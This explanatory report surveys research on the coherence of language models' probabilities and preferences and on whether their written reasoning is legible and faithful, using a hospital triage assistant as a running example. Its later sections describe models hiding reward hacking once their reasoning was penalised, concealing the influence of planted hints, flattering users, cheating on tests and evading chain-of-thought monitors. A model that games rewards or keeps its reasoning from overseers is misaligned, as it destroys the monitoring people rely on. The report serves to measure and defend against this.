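Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. A co-author has since agreed that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety. Exam questions and software tests give a model little opportunity to pursue a hidden goal, and RobertM points out that a deceptive model could look erratic but friendly while researchers were measuring it. The study is better evidence about reliability. When these models got a hard question wrong, another run was fairly likely to give a different answer, so repeated runs are an especially useful check on hard questions.

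### Testing whether probabilities add up

A model can give identical answers in every run and still contradict itself, because the contradiction may lie between its answers to different questions. Probabilities are useful for finding such contradictions because they have to obey exact rules. One is the law of total probability, in which z stands for each of the possible circumstances and P(X | z) is the probability of X in that circumstance:

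- P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 0.3, and the chance that a train is late at 0.5 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. These estimates imply that the train will be late with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. If the model answers 0.35 when asked directly, that answer differs from the implied probability by 0.13.

The arithmetic doesn't show which answer to correct. Lowering 0.35 to 0.22 would remove the contradiction, but so would raising the chance of a late train in the rain from 0.5 to 0.93.

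*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied this test to seven recent models in October 2026. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model must judge which kind each source is from its past reports. In separate queries, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the sources is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. Other items involve machinery faults, battery tests and chains of linked claims. Some items state all the underlying numbers, while others use words such as "usually".

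Potash uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), to measure the gap between the direct answer and the one implied by the parts. On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. The gap in the train example is 0.65. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

To find out how much of the gap was stable, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that...", "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". If a model's gaps on one item are +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average zero and look like noise. If they are +0.30, +0.35 and +0.25, the model makes nearly the same mistake each time. Over all the items:

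- noise² = the average variance of the three gaps within an item
- persistent² = the average of (mean gap)² − noise²/3

The subtraction is necessary because three noisy gaps rarely average exactly zero, even if the model has no stable contradiction. The table gives the results in log-odds, with 95% intervals for the persistent part.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
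| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

(The persistent part can exceed the average gap because it gives extra weight to large gaps and comes from a smaller set of items. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few.)

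Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but averaging over several wordings would reduce GLM's more. If the noise is independent between wordings, averaging over ten of them would reduce GLM's typical gap from about 0.54 to 0.20, but Gemini's only from 0.57 to 0.32. Gemini's gap would not fall below about 0.28 however many wordings were averaged. The estimates rest on only 57 items, so the intervals are wide and GLM's advantage is likely but not certain.

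Potash asked each wording only once, so the noise includes both sampling variation and sensitivity to wording. Running one wording ten times would remove only the sampling variation. The three wordings are also very similar, so a gap that persists across them might still change with a freer rewording.

The persistent gaps mostly varied from item to item instead of being consistently in one direction, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove them. They were close to zero when the item stated every number and needed only a short calculation. They were largest for chains of linked claims described in words, where the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

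Within every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. Some of this association is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap is still a useful warning because it can be measured without an answer key.

No single rule shows which answer to trust. In cases with large gaps, the answer implied by the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) found a similar split between two systems that sort text into categories. On a set of customer requests, starting with broad categories lowered the accuracy of one system, Jev, by 22.9 percentage points and raised that of the other, Laya, by 21.3. A hospital considering whether to split triage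 into smaller questions should test whether this makes its own assistant more accurate.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. The two models with the smallest average gaps reasoned the least, and when Potash compared three wordings of the same question, answers were no more or less coherent when the wording drew more reasoning. Hägele and colleagues measured how much a model's errors vary rather than how far its answers contradict each other, so their findings don't conflict with this result.

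### Bets that a model is sure to lose

If someone bets at odds based on contradictory probabilities, an opponent can choose a set of bets, which economists call a Dutch book, that makes money whatever happens. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities allow no Dutch book if and only if they obey the laws of probability.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this to score 15 models. They gave the models a stock's returns over 60 days and asked in separate queries how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. One model gave a probability of 40.00% to a range just below zero, 38.33% to the range just above, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. The first two probabilities add up to only 78.33%.

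An opponent could buy a ticket for each of the two smaller ranges, at $40.00 and $38.33, and sell the model a ticket for the combined range at $81.67. Each ticket pays $100 if the return falls in its range. If the return falls in the combined range, the opponent collects $100 on one of the smaller-range tickets and pays the model $100 on the combined one. Otherwise, no ticket pays. The opponent keeps the $3.34 difference in price in both cases.

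Doubling the bets would double the profit, which is why *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book as something that either exists or doesn't. Andrews and Sarkar instead cap the total stake:

- arbitrage profit = the largest profit an opponent can guarantee for each dollar staked

In the example this is 3.34/300, or about 0.011. To make the probabilities fit together, at least one of them must move by at least this much, and here moving each of the three by about 1.1 percentage points is enough.

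The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference. The models' accuracy varied by only about 10%. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but as with other tests of consistency, a low profit doesn't prove that the forecasts are good.

Andrews and Sarkar then tested remedies on GPT-OSS-120B. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. The contradictions were therefore mostly stable, not due to chance. Asking about all 14 ranges in a single query almost eliminated them, presumably because the model could make its answers add up. Supplying the share of past days in each range helped somewhat, but telling the model to work out those shares itself made the contradictions considerably worse. Adding a news headline about the company also made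 them considerably worse.

Irrelevant remarks also made the model's answers less coherent. The guaranteed profit rose sharply when the user added a gut feeling of "around 70%" or said they felt optimistic, and even a comment about having had coffee raised it. These experiments used the most coherent of the 15 models, so chance variation may matter more in the others.

### Testing whether preferences fit together

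Preferences can contradict each other too. Suppose a model prefers A to B, and prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A. It should then prefer A+ to B. If it prefers B to A+, its preferences form a cycle and no ranking fits them.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) of the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab looked for such circles. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from worst to best. One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of a person's life, each lasting ten minutes. Models chose between every rung and each of 30 fixed alternatives in 20 trials per pair, half of them with the options in reverse order. A model passes on a given ladder and alternative if its rate of choosing the ladder outcome never falls from one rung to the next.

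On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. In an example on the *Incoherent Values?* website, GLM-4.5 had to choose between human happiness and saving an alligator's life. It chose happiness less often when the person was happy than when they were only mildly happy, and less often at the highest level of happiness than at the level below. The models did know the order of the levels, since they picked the better of two levels from the same scale 97.3% of the time.

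The table shows the pass rates of the six models that the researchers tested with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. The overall average includes an early version of GLM-4.5 that had not yet been trained as an assistant. That version passed only 10.1% of the time, and the average without it is 62.8%.

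The pass rate doesn't separate chance variation from stable contradiction, because each result depends on 140 choices and one stray choice can be enough to fail the test. A model that prefers the ladder outcome at every rung but picks the wrong option at random in 2% of trials would pass only about 11% of the time. With random errors in 0.2% of trials, it would pass about 79% of the time, close to the best score in the study.

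The researchers set the temperature to zero, which should make random slips rare, and they report that most choices were decisive. Stable contradictions may therefore explain many of the failures. But the researchers also measured how well each set of seven rates fitted the nearest curve that never falls, and the fit averaged 0.93 out of 1, so many of the failures are probably small dips in a pattern that mostly rises.

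### The dispute over emergent values

Ajayi and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Mazeika and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that language models have coherent values and that larger models have more coherent ones. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a fixed list and found that a single scale of value fitted the choices well. Ajayi and colleagues reply that fitting a scale to existing choices is easy, and that a real test is whether the values extend to new cases.

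The two findings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. A scale can fit most of a model's choices well even if those choices often don't reflect small improvements, and the fit of 0.93 suggests this is roughly what happens. Still, a model whose earlier choices fitted a pattern may not make a sensible choice in a new case.

The evidence on model size is weaker. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. But Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons can't isolate the effect of size, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones. They also found that models did worst on outcomes about religion and personal freedom, and suggest that this reflects disagreement in the training data. But those categories contain only one and three ladders, too few to support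 an explanation.

### Trades that extract money, and what reduced the violations

Circular preferences are as exploitable as contradictory probabilities. Suppose a model holds B but prefers A to B, A+ to A, and B to A+. It pays a dollar to exchange B for A, another to exchange A for A+, and a third to exchange A+ for B. These trades, which economists call a money pump, leave the model with B again and three dollars poorer.

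In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using such exploits to evaluate and train models. He cites Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who built both Dutch books and money pumps against language models. His own contribution is a theoretical argument for tests based on theorems like de Finetti's, because a model that passes one can't fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same answers. Checking only that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% doesn't provide this guarantee.

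One of Andrews's tests checks whether a model's spending choices contradict each other. Suppose a model buys basket X when it could have afforded basket Y, and later buys Y when X would have cost less. No stable preference explains both purchases. A standard index measures how severe such contradictions are, and a score of 1 means there are none. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged over 0.997 in an earlier experiment, higher than people averaged in similar experiments. But the model chose between only two goods at a time, which leaves little room for contradictions.

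Several approaches have reduced violations in the surveyed work. Tak and colleagues found that models that used more reasoning tokens broke fewer rules of rational choice. Chadwick and colleagues reduced violations by correcting models' outputs after they were generated. Qiu and colleagues trained models on the predictions of a program that updates probabilities correctly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Chandak and colleagues rewarded models for accurate forecasts, and the forecasts contradicted each other less even though coherence was not part of the reward. However, assigning models expert roles such as "economist" made their spending choices less consistent.

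Andrews stresses that a model no one can exploit may still have terrible beliefs and preferences. A triage assistant that ranked patients strictly by age would pass every test for circular preferences.

### Finding the right remedy for a triage assistant

A hospital could combine these methods by asking its assistant four questions about each of 100 patients: how likely the patient is to need admission, how likely they are to have pneumonia, and how likely they would be to need admission with and without pneumonia. The hospital would ask each question in three wordings, five times per wording, then calculate the gap between the assistant's direct estimate of the chance of admission and the chance implied by its other three answers.

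If the gap changes between identical runs, averaging more runs will help. If it is steady within each wording but differs between wordings, more runs would waste money, and the hospital should average over several wordings or use the one that clinicians find most accurate. If the gap is the same in all fifteen runs, neither kind of averaging will remove it. The hospital could then try asking all four questions in one query, but clinicians would still have to check the new answers against real outcomes, because answers that add up can still be wrong.

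## Checking that written reasoning can be followed and matches the answer

A nurse who reviews a triage label can read the assistant's reasons for it. How much the reasons help her depends on whether she can understand them, whether the label follows from them, and whether they describe what actually led the assistant to the label.

Suppose a 58-year-old man has chest pain, and the nurse's note adds that she thinks he can wait. The assistant writes that the pain gets worse when he presses on his ribs, which suggests a strained muscle, and labels him routine. The reasoning is legible, meaning easy to follow, and it supports the label. But when a tester deletes only the nurse's opinion, the assistant labels the man urgent every time, citing his age. The original reasoning is therefore not faithful, because it never mentions the nurse's opinion, which changed the label.

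### Measuring whether a reader can follow

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a judge model score reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. A model loses legibility points for switching to another language. Coverage measures whether the text contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer. The researchers scored only reasoning that led to correct answers on hard questions, because muddled reasoning behind a wrong answer may just show that the question was too difficult.

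They checked the judge by damaging good reasoning, for instance by rewriting it in an invented language or deleting the most important step, and the scores fell as they should. They then scored five models from 2025. Legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. Scores this high are useful for spotting a later decline, but they hardly distinguish one model from another. The judge was itself a strong model, so it may follow steps that a less expert reader would find too abrupt.

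In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave a small model the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and had it finish the problem. They repeated this with increasingly long parts.

- transfer utility = the small model's average accuracy over all the lengths shown

If the small model solves 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the problems at four successive lengths, the transfer utility is 50%. The researchers applied this measure to about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests.

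GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but came 11th for transfer utility. Emmons and colleagues' judge had given the same model 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, so reasoning that looks complete to a strong reader can still fail to help a weak one. The overall correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was only −0.39. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy, at 70%, and came first and third for transfer utility, so Roytburg and colleagues overstate the pattern when they conclude that the most accurate models rank lowest. Both models write at great length, which helps a small model but would not help a nurse with patients waiting.

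Following an argument is also easier than checking it. Small models were much better at picking out wrong solutions in mathematics when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 (F1 score 0.85) than when it came from GPT-OSS-120B (0.47). The F1 score falls with both missed errors and false alarms. On science questions, transfer utility made no difference once the researchers allowed for length, probably because the small models didn't know enough science to recognise a false statement.

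### How reasoning becomes hard to read

Training that rewards only correct answers does little to encourage clear writing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives examples from an experimental model late in reinforcement learning, including the phrase "using code to compute is parted of conversation". The testers found it hard to answer even simple questions from this text, such as whether the model thought it was being tested. In a 2026 study discussed below, some of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning was pure gibberish.

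Pressure to be brief can have a similar effect. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a task in which a model had to track coin flips while a penalty discouraged long reasoning. The model began abbreviating, and readers could no longer be sure what it was reasoning about. The post calls such a reward "in conflict" because it penalizes text that the model needs for the task.

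If a hospital wants one-line reasons, forcing the assistant to do all its reasoning in one line might make it write in code. The hospital could avoid this by letting the assistant reason at whatever length it needs and then write a separate line for the nurse, but it would then have to check that the line leaves out nothing important.

### Training a model to be easier to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train for legibility directly. They trained a "prover" to write solutions and a smaller "verifier" to judge whether the solutions were correct. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier became harder to fool over several rounds of training.

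Solutions that were easier for the small verifier to check were also easier for people to check. But the sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to find, so the method also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong answers. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss known as the legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to verify. Training changes only the translator, so the solver stays as accurate as before. Legibility improved in the experiments, but it was judged qualitatively, and the paper leaves a large study with human readers for later. The paper also suggests that the original tax arose partly because the 2024 prover had no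 chance to reason before writing its proof. If so, part of the tax came from the experiment's design, and developers could avoid it.

Neither method makes reasoning faithful. A translator can only work from the solution it receives. If the solver followed the nurse's opinion about the man with chest pain but wrote only about his ribs, even a perfect translation would leave out the nurse's opinion.

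### Scanning for reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer. The scanner needs only the finished text, so a tester can run it on old records without querying the model again. It uses six categories of inconsistency, shown here with invented examples from triage.

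| Category | What is wrong with the reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | It doesn't engage with the question | "The nurse wants a label for this patient" |
| Contradictory | It argues for incompatible conclusions | The fever is harmless, and it is an emergency |
| Confused | It wanders without building towards a conclusion | Symptoms and drug names in no clear order |
| Reversed | It reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another | "So he is urgent", then the label "routine" |
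| Abandoned | It raises a point that the answer ignores | The advice must mention his blood thinners, but doesn't |
| Perfunctory | It is too thin to have produced so specific an answer | "Chest pain", then a detailed treatment plan |

A judge model goes through the categories in this order and assigns the first that fits. If none fits, the case is consistent, and if there is no answer, the case doesn't count. Considering several options before settling on one is not an inconsistency, and neither is a one-letter answer that follows from long reasoning. The judge doesn't assess whether the answer is correct.

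Santano tested the scanner on 60 transcripts, creating most of the inconsistent ones by editing real reasoning or answers. The results depended heavily on which model acted as judge. DeepSeek V4 Flash often failed to produce a usable verdict, and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed many of the subtler cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, identifying about three-quarters of the reversals but none of the five contradictory cases. It labelled every consistent transcript correctly and mislabelled only about one other transcript as consistent, so many of its mistakes were probably confusions between types of inconsistency.

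She then scanned three models' answers to existing safety tests. The results exclude GPT-5.4 because it returned no reasoning under the settings she used. The table shows the share of answers that the scanner marked inconsistent on three sets of about 100 questions.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended moral dilemmas | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Multiple choice: which stage of AI development a text comes from | 26% | 15% | 7% |
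| Multiple choice: what the model can influence | 6% | 17% | 2–7% |

DeepSeek's rate was 12% on another set of multiple-choice questions, about telling tests from real use. A test of harmful behaviour in a simulated company produced no inconsistencies, but it had only one scenario.

These rates don't reliably measure how often models contradict themselves, because in most of the flagged cases the reasoning was absent or perfunctory. Perfunctory reasoning made up most of Gemini's 26%, but Google provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have been thorough. In a DeepSeek example, the reasoning field was empty, so there was nothing for the answer to contradict.

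Even some of the other examples are doubtful. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning settled on "a brief refusal" to a question about drilling that might kill alien organisms, and the model then gave one. The scanner marked the reasoning as abandoned because it also included the option of adding some general remarks. In a clearer case, Gemini's reasoning summary ended by favouring one option and its answer gave another, though the summary may have omitted a final switch between them. A hospital that uses such a scanner should count reversals separately from missing or thin reasoning, and have someone read the reversals.

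A low rate doesn't prove much either. The reasoning about the chest pain would pass the scan, and Santano acknowledges that a consistent transcript can still be a rationalisation.

### Adding a hint to see whether the model admits it

Nobody can read a model's computation well enough to see directly what drove an answer. Researchers instead plant an influence and look for it in the reasoning:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
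2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a colleague chose B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases admits that the hint had an influence.

In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that the model used. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

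Some figures from 2026 look much better. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open model. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 88% of them, but the answer shown to the user mentioned it in only 33%. In more than half of the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence that the reasoning mentioned. A separate line written for the nurse could leave out influences in the same way.

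The 88% may be too high, because it comes from counting keywords. A model can mention that a colleague chose B without giving that as the reason for its own choice of B. *Lie to Me*, another study from March 2026, found 82.6% of responses faithful with an automatic method that relied partly on matching keywords, but 69.7% with a Claude Sonnet model as the judge. For hints that expressed the user's own opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The rise from 25% in 2025 to 70% or more in 2026 can't be read as progress, because the models, hints and scoring all differed.

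### Where the hint comes from

A triage assistant may also pick up opinions from a patient's record, which it looks up with a software tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters where the model finds the opinion. They gave 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue in either the user's message or a tool's results revealed which side the user would prefer. The cue either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history.

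The scoring was stricter than in most hint tests. Mentioning the preference wasn't enough, and the reasoning had to state an intention to tailor the answer to it. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the intention, then:

- unreported influence = F × (1 − V)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those admit it, unreported influence is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

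All 15 models admitted tailoring less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Unreported influence was 3 to 21 points higher for cues from tools. The models also admitted tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference.

The level of unreported influence is less certain than these comparisons. The cues favoured each of two sides equally often, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would match half of them by coincidence, with no influence to report. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue, but a model may take a position on one run and not on the next. A second judge model also counted more cases of reported influence than the first judge did for every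 model, although its results confirmed the main comparisons.

Instructions did little to help. Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap in unreported influence between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unreported influence from the user's message increased. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. More reasoning effort reduced unreported influence on GPT-OSS-120B by 5 to 12 points but had no clear effect for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

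### What happens when developers penalise the reasoning

Training away a bad motive found in a model's reasoning can backfire, and a training run at Google shows why. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for reward hacking in that run accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

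Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, specifies that the 61% is a fall in the frequency of terms related to hacking, and that features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common over the same period.

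If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the words used in the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved while it was getting worse.

This was one small run and not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them. The result also fits earlier work. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, reports that rewarding a model partly on a monitor's reading of its reasoning can improve its behaviour when the training pressure is light. But according to Naru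 News, cheating in OpenAI's research became less frequent but did not stop, and the reasoning no longer mentioned it.

Penalising a model for reasoning that mentions misbehaviour may teach it to stop misbehaving, or only to stop writing about it. Suppose a supplier penalised the triage assistant whenever its reasoning mentioned the nurse's opinion. The assistant might learn to ignore her opinion, or to keep following it but write about ribs instead. The reasoning would look better in both cases, so the supplier could tell them apart only by removing her opinion and seeing whether the label changed. Rewarding reasoning for sounding careful or impartial carries the same risk.

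Anthropic has had accidents like Google's. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview mistakenly exposed the model's reasoning to the training signal, and that this was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. A buyer therefore can't assume that a developer shielded a model's reasoning from the training signal just because it meant to.

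The translator approach carries less of this risk because it trains the explanation without changing the solver. The solver's own reasoning remains available as evidence, as long as someone saves it.

### Useful without being a full account

Emmons and colleagues think researchers should worry less about faithfulness, which nobody can measure directly, and more about whether a checker can use the reasoning to catch misbehaviour. They argue that a model can't solve a hard enough problem without writing out steps, so if a harmful action requires solving such a problem, the incriminating steps have to appear in the text, even if the text leaves out much of the computation.

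There is good evidence from programming that reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. Naru News describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model could cheat by ending the tests early. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. *CoT Monitoring* found that a weaker model can monitor a stronger one, using GPT-4o to monitor o3-mini.

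The results are much worse for subtler influences. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to detect answers that followed the user's preference. Its score was the chance that it would rate such an answer as more suspicious than one that didn't follow a preference, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it could see the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised its score by at most 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool.

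The argument from hard problems explains both results. A model has to plan to end the tests early without being noticed, but it can lean towards somebody's politics without planning, so this bias doesn't have to appear in the written reasoning. Triage is probably more like the political case. If the assistant assigns the same labels with its reasoning switched off, it doesn't need the written steps, and they may only justify a label it would have given anyway.

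Newer models may also need less written reasoning. According to the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's Astra can do much more than its predecessor without any written reasoning and has more control over what it writes. The post quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". In July 2025, he was one of about forty researchers who called such monitoring a "fragile" opportunity. TNW (2026) reported in September that Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor when the model tried to evade oversight.

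How faithful the assistant's reasons need to be depends on what the reader is checking. If the reason is "fever, under three months old", the nurse can confirm the label from the note and the protocol, whatever led the assistant to it. For the man with chest pain, some facts favour "urgent" and others "routine", so the assistant can always cite the ones that suit its label. Unfaithful reasons therefore do the most harm in borderline cases, where the nurse most needs help. They also mislead anyone investigating a complaint, who wants to know both why the assistant chose the label and whether it was defensible.

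### Checking a triage assistant's reasons

A hospital can test legibility and consistency together by hiding the assistant's label. One group of nurses reads the patient's note and the assistant's reasoning, says which label the reasoning supports, and marks any step they can't follow. Another group predicts the label from the note alone. If the first group identifies the assistant's label no more accurately than the second, the reasoning adds no useful information about the assistant's decision.

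To check faithfulness, the tester could take 200 borderline patients whom the assistant labels urgent and add a remark that a colleague thinks the patient can wait. The remark should go in the nurse's message in one version and in the patient's record in another. Suppose that, in the second version, 24 labels change to routine and the written reasoning mentions the remark's influence in six of those cases. That leaves 18 changes, or 9% of the patients, where the reasoning doesn't mention it. The tester should also rerun the original notes without the remark. If five labels still change to routine, some of the 18 changes are probably due to chance.

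The tester should score the line that nurses will see separately from the full reasoning, and run a sample with reasoning switched off to see whether the assistant needs it. The hospital should also ask the supplier whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning, including by accident. If it did, the absence of bad reasons in the written reasoning is weak evidence of good behaviour, and the hospital should rely instead on whether changing the remark changes the labels.

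## Reducing inconsistency by voting, checking and training

A hospital whose triage assistant contradicts itself can ask it each question several times and take the most common answer. The hospital can also look for answers that contradict each other and revise one of them, have an ordinary program apply the rules, or pay to train the assistant further. Each method costs more than the one before, and none removes every kind of contradiction.

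### Why ordinary training leaves contradictions in place

Developers mostly train a model on one answer at a time. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for each answer it writes. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, the two objectives are:

- supervised fine-tuning: maximise the sum of log p(y | x) over the examples
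- reinforcement learning: maximise the sum of the average reward for y over the prompts x

Each term in these sums involves a single prompt, so the sums don't penalise contradictions between answers to different prompts. Pres and colleagues blame this for many of the inconsistencies in current models. In their example, two users ask about the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate (MSG). One asks "MSG is safe and just adds flavor, right?" and the other asks "MSG is harmful for you, right?" If the people who rate answers prefer a model that agrees with them, "yes" earns a high score in both conversations, and only someone who saw both would notice the contradiction.

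A model that learned the correct answer to every question would also be consistent, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency could emerge this way, but they think developers have nearly used up the easily available text. Their argument is strongest where training rewards something other than the truth, such as pleasing the user.

Another possible cause is that a model learns the same thing separately for each form it takes. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested this by giving every word fragment up to eight unrelated code numbers, as if the same English text came in eight alphabets. A model that linked the alphabets could learn English once and use it in all of them. They trained models of six sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters, on 131 billion tokens split evenly between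 the alphabets.

Models trained with more alphabets learned more slowly and ended up worse at predicting text. One mid-sized model needed five times as many training steps to reach a given level with eight alphabets as with one. This disadvantage disappeared when the researchers started each word with the same internal representation in every alphabet. The models could therefore share representations across alphabets, but ordinary training didn't lead them to do so.

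Howe and Wingate then added passages that gave the same text in two alphabets. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most conditions this didn't help them predict ordinary text. It did help with eight alphabets, though at the largest size only when translations made up half of the training data. A model can therefore learn to convert one form into another without merging what it knows about them. If the same is true of concepts, training a model on definitions next to examples might not make it use one rule for both.

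In a second experiment, a small model learned facts about 15,000 invented people. When trained only on short biographies, it could complete 83.8% of the facts in a biography. Training it on both biographies and questions with answers about the same facts reduced this to 18.8%, although it answered nearly all the questions correctly. The figure was 51.5% when each format had a separate alphabet. Learning one format evidently left less room in the model for the other. The researchers had chosen the number of people to strain the model's capacity, so a larger model's accuracy would probably fall much less.

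They make no claim about the largest models, though they cite research in which frontier models could complete a fact in a passage resembling Wikipedia but couldn't give the same fact in answer to a question. That looks like the same failure, but it may have other causes.

### Voting over several answers

The easiest way to reduce inconsistency is to sample several answers and take the most common one. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced this method for written reasoning in 2022 and called it "self-consistency". With 40 sampled solutions per problem on a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

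For a yes/no question, if each answer is right with probability q and the n answers are independent, then:

- chance that the vote is right = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n.

| Chance that a single answer is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

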